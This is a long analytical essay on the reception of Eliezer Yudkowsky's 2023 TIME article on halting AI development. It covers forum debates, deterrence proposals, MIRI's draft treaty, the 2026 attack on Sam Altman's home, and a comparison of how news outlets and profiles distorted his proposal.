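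Forum readers noticed the resemblance between Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM. One who worked in Washington policy could not understand why AI policy people treated any mention of military force as a gaffe, when people in Washington would consider it a gaffe to rule force out. Someone replied that colleagues had called Yudkowsky's sentence one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and had cited mocking Twitter threads as evidence. A third reader thought the two proposals were broadly similar, but said Yudkowsky had given officials no escalation ladder and had not explained how to reach an agreement or detect cheating. A LessWrong user discussing the TIME article had hoped for something even closer to MAIM, in which countries would sabotage one another's AI projects until nobody could build a dangerous one.

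Researchers have questioned how stable such a standoff would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on whether each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Keeping the peace therefore depends largely on the milder steps of the ladder, which are absent from the TIME passage.

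MIRI published its own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimated that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The overview lists sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, followed by disruption of their AI development "if needed".

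The draft also gives "rogue" a more exact meaning. It would prohibit any concentration of computing power greater than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside supervised sites. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025. A small company's server room could therefore break the rules, whereas readers in 2023 had probably pictured a huge complex visible to satellites. The coalition would presumably send inspectors long before aircraft, but a low limit means many more possible violations, and so more occasions for the dispute that the passage started.

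By the autumn of 2026 governments and armies were treating data centres as targets for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky. *Former Obama Official* (lee_the_agent, 2026) relayed press reports that Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under Obama, wanted the United States to rehearse responses to Chinese AI development, including strikes on data centres. TIME itself ran a news article, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026), about attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

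In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands, but Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. This is evidence against the view that any attack on a nuclear power's data centres would start a nuclear war. The evidence is mild because the two countries had already been fighting for years, whereas Yudkowsky's allies might attack in peacetime.

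### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

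One of the first reports, The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown* (2026), stated that nobody had disclosed a motive. Three days later Fortune's headline for the Associated Press report called the suspect an "AI doomer". Reporters had meanwhile found his online writing. The Decoder (2026) reported that on the Discord chat server of the lobby group PauseAI he had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. In December he had written there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

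PauseAI said that he had posted about 34 messages over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI and a similarly named group both condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but also called fear about AI justified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the argument that followed on X, some users replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the paper that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he thought it was time to consider how to keep people from drawing extremist conclusions from the community's debates.

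*It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026), a blog post from the same week, described the suspect as a reader of Yudkowsky. Many people have read Yudkowsky, so this shows little about what motivated the suspect. The passages that Lozano and Oyekanmi quote from the court papers concern extinction and AI executives, and mention neither Yudkowsky nor airstrikes. If his writing did influence the suspect, the claim that everyone will die seems more likely to have done so than a sentence about what governments should do under a treaty.

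Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in the days after the attack, condemning it and arguing that such attacks could not work. If an executive disappeared, the company would appoint another, and if a company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. He wrote that a parent, however desperate, cannot cure a child's cancer by killing puppies. He wanted Altman to fear only the ordinary force of the law, not "fire in the night".

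A commenter who agreed with him thought the comparison would not persuade the people who needed persuading. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an attacker would believe that Altman was helping to cause the race and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacements is a better answer to that belief than the puppy comparison.

He also relied on evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones do not work and 90% that peaceful ones do. Another objected that violent movements that win write the history afterwards and play down what they did.

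Yudkowsky accepted that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but he refused to stop discussing extinction just because some disturbed person might react badly. He also accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of taunting his side to prove its sincerity through violence. He called them bad apples and noted that another accelerationist had objected to one such post.

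### Did opponents invent quotations?

In the same essay, Yudkowsky accused some accelerationists of inventing quotations in which he called for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". He had used neither phrase in TIME. He thought his actual words showed, even out of context, that he meant governments using force to defend a ban that was already working. He was partly right, since "airstrike" implies a government and "rogue" implies a rule, but a reader could not tell from those nine words that the rule was a future treaty that most great powers would already have joined.

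Published examples fit the charge only loosely. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by Andreessen Horowitz in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the people warning about AI were "already calling for physical violence". He gave no quotation to support this. His description is hostile and distorts the proposal by omitting governments and the treaty, but it is not an invented quotation. Aktagon's 2026 summary of the essay, also titled *Why AI Will Save the World*, attributes extreme beliefs about airstrikes and "nuclear war to prevent AI development" to the AI safety movement. That presents a risk Yudkowsky would accept as a method he recommends.

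Haldar's blog post *AI doomers will doom us* comes closest to a made-up quotation. It puts "it's better to provoke nuclear war than get to AGI" in quotation marks as a label for an argument. Haldar does not say that Yudkowsky wrote those words, though a reader could easily think so. A reader commenting on the newsletter Human Progress wrote, without using quotation marks, of evidence that would "justify bombing datacenters". The news site Futurism put "bomb datacenters" in the web address of its 2023 report, but it quoted the airstrike sentence accurately and kept the condition about countries outside the agreement.

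None of these examples uses the phrase "nuking datacenters" or attributes an invented quotation to Yudkowsky. His charge was mainly about social media posts, so it may still be true of those. The sympathetic LessWrong writer reported in 2023 that many people online were treating a willingness to risk nuclear war as a wish to "nuke people".

Yudkowsky's critics usually replied that he had "pretty much said that". They had a point about the word "bombing", since an airstrike on a building is a bombing, and his defenders used the word too. The LessWrong writer explained that the purpose of being willing to "bomb a data center" was to stop anyone from building one.

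## News reports of the following days compared with the article

Fox News and the New York Post had reported on the TIME article by 30 March, the day after it came out, and Vice followed on 31 March. Most of these were reaction reports, so readers can compare their wording with Yudkowsky's almost line by line.

The table compares eight English-language reports. Six are about the article, and they come from the general news sites Vice and Futurism, the data-centre trade publication DatacenterDynamics, Business Insider (Bhaimiya, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*), Fox News (2023) and the New York Post. A Christian blogger reposted the Fox News report under a heading that began *MOST FRIGHTENING HORROR MOVIE EVER IS NOT SCIENCE FICTION*, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck shared the New York Post's report through his website. The other two, Asher's report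 for The Independent and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, cover the question at the White House.

These eight reports are a convenience sample. They are easy to find by searching for the article or the question, their full text is still available in the original or a copy, and they come from different kinds of outlet. The table leaves out obvious rewrites of other outlets' reports.

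| Report | Headline | Label for Yudkowsky | Airstrike sentence | Treaty condition | Outside expert | Link to the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI" | AI theorist, AI researcher | In full | Kept in the quotation, lost in the commentary | None interviewed | An unnamed forum, in an old anecdote |
| Futurism | "AI expert bomb datacenters" (from the web address) | Machine learning researcher | In full, split in two | Partly kept | None | None |
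| DatacenterDynamics | Opens with a call to be ready to "blow up rogue data centers" | Leading AI safety researcher | In full | Kept | None | None |
| Bhaimiya, Business Insider | "An AI researcher … says we should 'shut it all down' …" | AI researcher | In full | Partly kept | Henry Ajder, on competition between companies | None |
| Fox News | "AI expert warns Elon Musk-signed letter doesn't go far enough …" | AI expert, decision theorist | Absent | Only "international cooperation" | None | None |
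| New York Post | "AI expert slams Elon Musk-signed pause letter" (from the web address) | AI expert, decision theorist | Absent | Only "international cooperation" | None | None |
| Asher, The Independent | "Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks …" | Expert, unnamed | Absent | Absent | None | None |
| Mediaite | "Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room …" | Expert, unnamed | Absent | Absent | None | None |

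"Partly kept" means that the report quotes "a country outside the agreement" but omits Yudkowsky's call for governments to make such an agreement. Futurism refers instead to "future anti-AI sanctions", and Bhaimiya to a worldwide ban. Readers of either could infer that some rule would exist, but would have to guess who had agreed to it.

None of the eight reports quotes anyone who had examined Yudkowsky's argument. Ajder, an AI commentator who advised part of Meta, talked about companies racing to be first. Three reports quote remarks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made before the article came out. Reporters could have quoted Christiano's 27 disagreements, which had been public for nine months, without waiting for an interview. The eight reports also don't mention *AGI Ruin* or the clarifications Yudkowsky was posting on Twitter that week.

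The reporters who gave background took it mostly from other media. Futurism and Bhaimiya cited an article by Bloomberg's Ellen Huet, who had called Yudkowsky an AI "doomer" earlier in March. DatacenterDynamics reported that he had cried all night when OpenAI was founded, citing a podcast it did not name. At least one reporter therefore seems to have known about his interviews, though perhaps only from a clip or a quotation on social media.

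### "Expert" and "researcher"

Several of the labels for Yudkowsky probably came from the author's note that TIME printed with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Fox News and the New York Post kept the note's term "decision theorist" in the text but put "AI expert" first.

Other reporters changed the description of Yudkowsky's work. Bhaimiya wrote that he had been working on artificial general intelligence since 2001, which omits the note's word "aligning" and makes him sound like someone trying to build it. Futurism's label, "machine learning researcher", is the least accurate. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems such as ChatGPT learn from data, while the research he was known for was mostly mathematical theory about how an ideal agent should reason. A week after the article, The Daily Hodl's *Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI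 Changes Are Implemented* (2023), a report on a cryptocurrency news site, called him an "AI research pioneer".

AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* describes Yudkowsky in three different ways. He is an "AI researcher" in the headline, a "leading artificial intelligence researcher" in the line below it, and a leading AI *safety* researcher in the text. The last description is accurate, and the headline could have included the word "safety" too.

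There were some grounds for calling Yudkowsky an expert. He had spent more than twenty years on the question he was writing about, and Altman had publicly credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind find money. But the label "AI expert" left out what he was an expert in and that other experts thought his estimate far too high. Readers who saw only that an AI expert expected everyone on Earth to die could easily have assumed that most AI experts agreed. This mistake was more likely with the two White House reports, which do not name him, because their readers could not look him up.

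Altman's praise also changed in the retelling. In the tweet that DatacenterDynamics quoted, he wrote that it was "possible at some point" that Yudkowsky would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up the development of AGI, which Yudkowsky wanted to stop. Bhaimiya wrote that Altman said Yudkowsky "deserves" the prize, although she added Huet's theory that the remark was a jab.

### How the main claim came through

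Five of the six reports on the article, all except Vice's, kept the main condition on Yudkowsky's prediction. Fox News, the New York Post, Futurism and Bhaimiya quoted his sentence that the "most likely result" of building a superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances is that everyone dies. DatacenterDynamics quoted a different sentence, which includes the words "under present conditions". Only Futurism, which mocked him for "but what about the children" posturing, quoted his statement that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves.

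The reporters did worse at explaining why an AI would kill anyone. The article explained little of this, because Yudkowsky had left out the arguments that his forum readers already knew. Fox News supplied its own explanation, in which an AI decides that the best solution to its assigned problem is "annihilating all life on Earth". This resembles his old paperclip example but is not in the TIME article. Bhaimiya wrote that AI "does not care for us", in the present tense and about AI in general, whereas Yudkowsky was describing what people would probably get if they built a far more capable system without careful preparation. Her readers might reasonably have thought he meant ChatGPT, which he had told the Bankless hosts not to worry about.

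Futurism also wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". He had listed specific measures for governments to take, and the phrase suggests that he would accept others. Futurism quoted most of the list right after, so an attentive reader could correct the impression.

### Reports made from other reports

Fox News and the New York Post used nearly the same quotations in the same order, and described the author in nearly the same words. One of them probably worked from the other. The Post counted more than 1,600 signatures on the pause letter and Fox more than 1,000, which suggests that Fox's report came first. Latin Times then rewrote the Post's report and named it as a source. Yudkowsky had written of an AI that "does not do what we want", and the wording drifted from there:

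| | Fox News | New York Post | Latin Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI might do | "disobey its creators" | "disobey its creators" | "rebel against its creators" |
| Yudkowsky's view of the letter's safety standard | It is "insufficient" | He "disputes" it | He "disputes" it |

An AI with no intention of rebelling can still fail to do what people want because they specified its goals badly. "Disobey" suggests a servant with a will of its own, and "rebel" recalls the robot films that Yudkowsky mocked at TED.

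The change in the second row is worse. The pause letter said companies should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Fox correctly reported that Yudkowsky wanted more than this. The New York Post wrote that he "disputes" the letter's statement, which taken literally means he would let companies go ahead without that confidence. The rest of the Post's report makes the mistake fairly obvious, but Latin Times repeated it.

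Fox News made a serious mistake of its own, but it did not spread. Fox wrote that countries "should even consider using nuclear weapons" and completed the sentence with a real quotation from Yudkowsky, which begins "if that's what it takes" and gives the aim of making large training runs less likely. In TIME, the words before that quotation are about being willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange". Risking that an enemy will use a nuclear weapon is a very different policy from using one. The error was harder to notice because the quoted words were accurate. The Post kept only the milder half of the passage, in which preventing a nuclear exchange is the lower priority, so the mistake did not reach Latin Times.

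Neither Fox nor the Post mentioned the airstrike. Without it, readers had no explanation for the remark about nuclear exchange and would naturally guess that Yudkowsky was proposing to use nuclear weapons. Fox also attributed the article to Newsweek, so a reader who wanted to check it would have looked in the wrong magazine first.

DatacenterDynamics gave the fullest account of the proposal, perhaps because its readers own data centers. It explained what alignment is and quoted the call for multinational agreements together with the airstrike sentence. It left out the nuclear sentence, which makes Yudkowsky sound more moderate than he was.

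### Vice's report

Vice ran its report under a photograph of the first nuclear test, the Trinity explosion of 1945. The report quotes more of the enforcement passage than any of the others, and it accurately includes the agreement, airstrike and nuclear sentences. Its mistakes are in Vice's own text around the quotations.

Vice reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." He had not proposed a nuclear threat, and the trigger for a strike would be the construction of a large cluster of chips, not research. He had, however, specified that the allies accepting the risk should be "nuclear countries", which suggests that their weapons may have been part of the pressure. This inference is more reasonable than Fox's claim about using the weapons, but Vice presented it as something Yudkowsky had said.

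Another mistake is technical. Yudkowsky asked for a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but Vice reported a ceiling on "power draw", the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Suppose a company trains a model in 100 days on 1,000 chips that each draw 700 watts, for a total of 700 kilowatts. With a tenth of the chips, it could do roughly the same calculations in 1,000 days while drawing only 70 kilowatts. A cap on power draw would therefore slow the company down without limiting how powerful a model it could eventually train, and more efficient chips would weaken the cap further. This looks like an honest slip. It would make Yudkowsky's policy easier to evade, but it does not make him seem more or less extreme.

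The most important change concerns the likelihood of war. Yudkowsky wrote of "some risk", but according to Vice, "Yudkowsky believes" that the only way to stop AGI is to take actions that "would inevitably cause a wider war" and kill millions or billions. The inevitability is Vice's own forecast, which the sentence presents as part of Yudkowsky's plan. Later in the report, Vice describes him as "willing to kill potentially billions of people".

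Vice based its forecast on the United States and China, which it considered the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres. It pointed out that the Pentagon had shot down a Chinese balloon that year, and it could not imagine Washington answering an airstrike on San Antonio with anything less than full force. This is a serious objection to bombing a nuclear power, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were raising similar ones. But Yudkowsky wanted both countries inside the agreement and proposed the strike for a country outside it. Vice had quoted that condition a few paragraphs earlier but left it out of its analysis. Vice's word "inevitably" was also too strong, as Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centres in 2026 suggest.

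The headline, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", is easier to defend than the text. Yudkowsky asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. By that ranking, governments that could prevent only one of the two should accept the nuclear war. A nuclear war might leave survivors, but he thought developing sufficiently advanced AI would almost certainly cause extinction, so the headline follows from his reasoning.

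The headline gives his conclusion without the premise it depends on. Readers in March 2023 knew advanced AI as a chatbot that wrote poems, so a preference for nuclear war over advanced AI would have sounded deranged to them. "Preferable" also suggests that he was recommending one of two options, when the treaty was meant to avoid both. A headline such as "Risk nuclear war to stop AI that would kill everyone, theorist says" is about as long and includes the premise.

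Vice was also the only one of the eight to argue with him. It called existing models "stochastic parrots", a phrase it credited to the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. It contrasted his fears with harms that had already happened, such as innocent Black people being jailed after faulty facial recognition, and with nuclear arsenals, whose effects are known. The nuclear comparison is the strongest of these points, because Yudkowsky was asking governments to accept a well-understood danger to avoid one whose size nobody could measure. The remark about parrots does not address his argument, which was about systems that nobody had built yet.

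Vice introduced Yudkowsky with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it. A user had posted it on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it. Vice called this his "previous claim to fame" but did not name the forum. The episode is unrelated to the reasons for pessimism that he had published on LessWrong, and none of the other seven reports refers to the forum, even indirectly.

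### The question at the White House

According to the White House transcript, the briefing began at 2:32 p.m. on 30 March 2023, less than 21 hours after the time stamp on the TIME article. Most of the briefing was about more pressing news, including Russia's arrest of the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich and a school shooting in Nashville. Just before Peter Doocy's turn, another reporter asked whether President Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game, calling this "not a life-or-death question".

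Doocy began with the pause letter. He said "one thousand of the world's smartest people" were warning of profound risks and wanted the government to regulate AI, and he asked whether it would. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October on matters such as data privacy and discrimination by automated systems. She also referred him to "a comprehensive process" under way across the government.

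Doocy then cited the unnamed expert who said that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause on AI development. When the laughter stopped, he asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a comprehensive process and said that the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns. Asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, she said, "we are taking this very seriously", and ended by thanking Doocy "for the drama".

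Doocy quoted only the words "literally everyone on Earth will die". In TIME, they describe the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under current conditions. Doocy dropped "most likely" and presented the deaths as the result of not pausing. This changes the meaning less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky expected companies to build such an AI unless governments stopped them, and in his closing lines he wrote without qualification that everyone will die "if we go ahead on this". Doocy's version is a fair summary of that ending, though not of the sentence he quoted. It also leaves out any time scale, so people in the room might have thought the expert meant soon.

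Doocy may have taken the line from his employer's website. Fox's report of the same day called Yudkowsky an AI expert, had the same six words in its headline, and mentioned his worry that models might be self-aware, which was the subject of Doocy's last question. But all of this except the description "AI expert" was also in TIME, so Doocy could equally have read the original.

Mediaite and Asher both place the briefing on a Friday, but the transcript is dated 30 March, which was a Thursday. Jean-Pierre's remarks fit that date. She says that the letter came out "yesterday", that the president will travel to Mississippi "tomorrow", and that the next day is the Trans Day of Visibility, which falls on 31 March. Asher's report appeared on Saturday 1 April. The shared error suggests that one relied on the other, or that both took the date from the same source.

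Mediaite printed most of the exchange accurately but treated it as a joke, with a headline about the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse". Asher made two more serious changes. He put Doocy's paraphrase about an indefinite pause inside the quotation marks, making it read as the expert's own words. He also had Jean-Pierre saying that the White House had seen the letter "from the institute", meaning MIRI, when she was talking about the pause letter, which came from a different institute. In Asher's version the White House seems to have read and considered Yudkowsky's warning, but nothing in the transcript suggests that anyone there had.

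Fox News' own account of the briefing named Yudkowsky and restored the full sentence, including "most likely result" and the condition about current circumstances. This was fairer to Yudkowsky, but the account placed Doocy's question straight after the long quotation, as though Doocy had read all of it aloud. Fox also asked Jean-Pierre for further comment. She referred Fox to the National Security Council, which had not replied after more than 24 hours. Two senators, Mike Rounds and Gary Peters, talked to Fox about regulating AI in general, and Peters said he planned a series of hearings.

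According to some later accounts, a reporter put the question to President Biden himself. In the transcript, only Jean-Pierre answers it. The mistake may come from Doocy's last question, which was about Biden's worries. TIME's later profile of Yudkowsky correctly says that the article "was referenced at a White House press briefing".

### Which changes were distortions

Most of the changes were simplifications, meaning that they would not lead readers to credit Yudkowsky with a claim he had not made. All six reports on the article left out the comparison with chess, the sentence about proteins and the possible exemption for biology, but readers would still have known that he expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone and wanted a worldwide ban. The New York Post's omission of airstrikes was also a simplification, though it made the proposal seem gentler. The references to Newsweek, Friday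 and "power draw" were errors, but they did not misrepresent his views.

The clear distortions are Fox's sentence about using nuclear weapons, Vice's references to nuclear threats and inevitable war, the Post's statement that Yudkowsky disputed the letter's safety standard, and Asher's misplaced quotation marks. Vice's headline is borderline, and people who find Yudkowsky's premise absurd will probably think it fairer than those who share it. The errors in Fox and Vice appeared where the reporters went from quoting the enforcement passage to paraphrasing it. Yudkowsky is partly responsible, because he did not say who would start the nuclear exchange, so each reporter had to supply an answer.

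Eight reports found by searching cannot show how common such mistakes were. Searches tend to return striking headlines, and they may miss local newspapers, broadcasts and anything that has since gone offline. The comparison also treats every report as equal, although Fox News reaches far more people than DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication about data centres. The one sentence about nuclear weapons in the Fox News report may have misinformed more readers than DatacenterDynamics had in total.

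## Features and profiles by reporters who interviewed him

Ellen Huet's feature on the movement around AI risk ran in Bloomberg Businessweek's issue of 13 March 2023, sixteen days before the TIME article, which evidently did not prompt it. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, focused more on the community than on its argument. She began with Sonia Joseph, who first read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and read it four times in her teens. The magazine promised an account of the movement's thinking, funding and living arrangements, and of "zealotry—and alleged abuse".

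Feature writers usually have time to interview people and read their work, while the reporters who covered the reaction mostly did neither. Five longer pieces give some idea of whether the extra time helped. In April 2023, the Washington Post published a guide to Silicon Valley's AI factions, which ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). Cade Metz's New York Times profile of Sam Altman, also run by NZ Herald (2023), appeared within days of the TIME article. In September 2023, Rolling Stone published Kushner's *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids* (2023), which contrasted Yudkowsky with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and TIME profiled Yudkowsky for its list of influential people in AI. Kevin Roose's New York Times profile, which DT Next also ran as *DoomsdAI*, dates from September 2025.

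| Piece | Interviewees | Forum posts cited | Steps of the argument explained | Who answers him | Person and community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in ITPro Today | None quoted | None, though it names LessWrong | None, only the conclusion | Unnamed critics, AI ethicists | Donors, fan fiction, "sect" |
| New York Times, in NZ Herald | Altman, his colleagues and brother | None | None | Altman | A hat and a "strange, sprawling online community" |
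| Rolling Stone, by Kushner | Yudkowsky, Kurzweil | None | Two: intelligence does not bring kindness, and how AI could kill | Kurzweil | His change of mind, told at length |
| TIME | Yudkowsky, a MIRI spokesperson | "Death With Dignity" | None | Nobody | Schooling, a selfie, MIRI's pensions |
| New York Times, in DT Next | Yudkowsky (several times), Soares, an AI researcher | "Death With Dignity" | Three, by name | Roose himself | About half the profile |

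None of the five pieces mentions *AGI Ruin*, but all of them cite something that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted on Twitter, either a selfie with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes or tweets about Yudkowsky's influence. The reporters had to explain why readers should care about a man with no degree or university post, and they could do that in one line by citing a tribute from Altman, even if he was partly joking.

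### What the interviews added

Kushner asked Yudkowsky about his life and got a clear account of why he thinks an AI's intelligence would not protect people from it, a step in his argument that he had left out of the TIME article. At 21, Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would know the right thing to do and would not kill everyone. By 2003 he had concluded that "there's nothing making AI automatically moral".

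Kushner was less careful elsewhere. He called Yudkowsky "the leading pioneer of artificial intelligence" and opened with a scenario in which tiny diamond bacteria kill everyone in the same second. In 2022 Yudkowsky had offered that scenario as the least a superintelligence could do, but he told Kushner it was the "prototypical visualization", so the emphasis was partly Yudkowsky's own. Kushner gave the reply to Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines by 2045. When pressed about risks, Kurzweil said that a more intelligent enemy who doesn't want you around is "not a good situation to be in". Yudkowsky would agree, but neither man discusses in the piece whether an AI would be an enemy.

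Roose explained more of the argument than the other four. He named orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion. He defined instrumental convergence loosely, as the idea that an AI pursuing a goal could adopt harmful strategies, and left out that very different goals converge on the same means.

Roose also put objections to Yudkowsky in person. Asked whether progress in studying the insides of AI models had changed his mind, Yudkowsky replied that nobody asks physicists whether recent discoveries have changed their minds about rocks falling off cliffs. That reply shows readers that he is unmoved but not why. His arguments in *AGI Ruin* about the limits of inspecting a model would have been a much better answer. When Roose asked about harms that AI was already causing, Yudkowsky compared himself to Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and said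 nobody should have expected Szilard to spend his time on factory workers poisoned by radium paint.

Five of the six reaction reports on the TIME article kept its main condition, that people build the AI under something like present circumstances, but none of the four longer features from 2023 did. Roose kept it by quoting a sentence from Yudkowsky's new book that includes the words "anything remotely like current techniques". The four features and Roose's piece all leave out the claim that people get only one attempt, and the reasons for thinking that safe behaviour learned in training will not last. Without these, it is hard to see why engineers could not fix a dangerous AI as they fix other machines.

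Reporters who had interviewed Yudkowsky gave the most accurate accounts of his sentence about airstrikes. Kushner mentioned multinational agreements just before the airstrike, and TIME wrote that the agreements would allow one "in the case of violations". Roose described a plan to bomb data centres if "rogue nations" broke international agreements. Roose and TIME both make the target sound like a country that had signed, which is milder than what Yudkowsky wrote. The Washington Post, which quotes no interview, wrote that he was "calling for American airstrikes on foreign data centers if necessary". It added the word "American" and distorted his proposal by leaving out the treaty.

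Both reporters who cited a forum post got it wrong. TIME reported that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity" and that Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. A colleague had already corrected both points in comments under the post. As evidence that the announcement was no joke, TIME cited MIRI's policy of not matching its employees' retirement savings. But the spokesperson who explained this policy said that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better", and nobody who believed the chance of survival was 0% would add "for better".

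Roose wrote that Yudkowsky was turning to "helping people accept their fate". In the post, Yudkowsky asks people to keep raising the odds of survival, however low they are, which is nearly the opposite. Roose made this mistake even though he had interviewed Yudkowsky several times and quoted a sentence from the post.

Interviewers reported facts that were not on the forum. Yudkowsky told TIME that before the Bankless podcast he had "expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, "So I doubled down on that." By his account, this response is why he went on so many other programmes, so the podcast contributed to his mainstream coverage even if no editor heard it. He also gave interviewers numbers he had avoided in *AGI Ruin*. TIME reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99%, and Roose's profile opens with 99.5%. Later in that profile, he tells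 people who trade such probabilities to "Stop making up these numbers."

### Religion and Roko's basilisk

Kushner thought Yudkowsky's predictions sounded like those of "a madman or a prophet", and Roose called him a "doomsday preacher". These comparisons are mostly rhetorical, but the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a more serious one. He told Kushner that the Singularity, the expected moment when machines overtake people, was "a new religion", with a Messiah and an Armageddon. Kushner applied the remark to Kurzweil, who hopes to bring back his dead father. Yudkowsky had told Horgan years earlier that he was not religious, and that humanity should just say "Oops" about religion and move on.

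Metz took the comparison to religion furthest in August 2025. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, Metz (2025) described Lighthaven as "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and noted the stained-glass windows on a building named after the mathematician Thomas Bayes. Lighthaven is a former hotel in Berkeley where the rationalists, the movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, hold their gatherings. The newsletter The Nerd Reich then covered his article under the heading *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*.

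In May 2026, a month after the attack on Altman's house, Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reported the philosopher Émile P. Torres's view that doomers and accelerationists share one futuristic faith. Torres calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival doctrines about the end of the world. The theory may describe Silicon Valley well, but if the people who want to stop AI and the people who want to speed it up are equally religious, calling them religious doesn't help a reader decide between them.

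None of the five pieces in the table mentions Roko's basilisk, the thought experiment that Vice had used to introduce Yudkowsky. It imagines a future AI that would punish people who foresaw it but didn't help build it, which is supposed to give them a reason to help now. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the idea made it famous. Vice may have chosen it because it is the first odd story people find about him. Reporters who had met him, or had looked into his donors, had newer material.

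### Metz and his critics

Zack M. Davis, who joined the movement in 2008 and now often disagrees with Yudkowsky, met Metz eight days after the Lighthaven article appeared. He published the interview under his initials as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (ZMD, 2025). In it, Davis told Metz that he was pushing a "rationalism as religion" angle in a way that didn't belong in a news article. Metz was also writing a book about the movement. Davis (2025) later published their emails and the transcript of a second conversation, on 2 October, with Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI employee.

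Davis asked why Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence and not Kurzweil's. Kurzweil promised immortality and fits the religious label much better, but no comparable movement grew up around him. Davis thought this was because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning made sense to people who already thought in scientific terms. His readers believed AI risk was literally real, like the risk of an asteroid strike, and didn't believe in it for comfort. This is a good argument that the religious comparison doesn't fully explain the movement, although a movement that recruits people with sensible essays can still behave like a church.

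They also argued about what anyone can know about the future. Metz had once said on a podcast that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want." Davis answered that when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of sun, it should be sunny about seven times in ten, and that one can judge forecasts about AI by the same standard. Metz distrusted trend lines because trends slow down or stop. Davis pointed out that Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against Christiano, who expects gradual progress. Davis argued that doubting that superhuman AI is near is also a judgement of probability, and needs reasons as much as Yudkowsky's view does.

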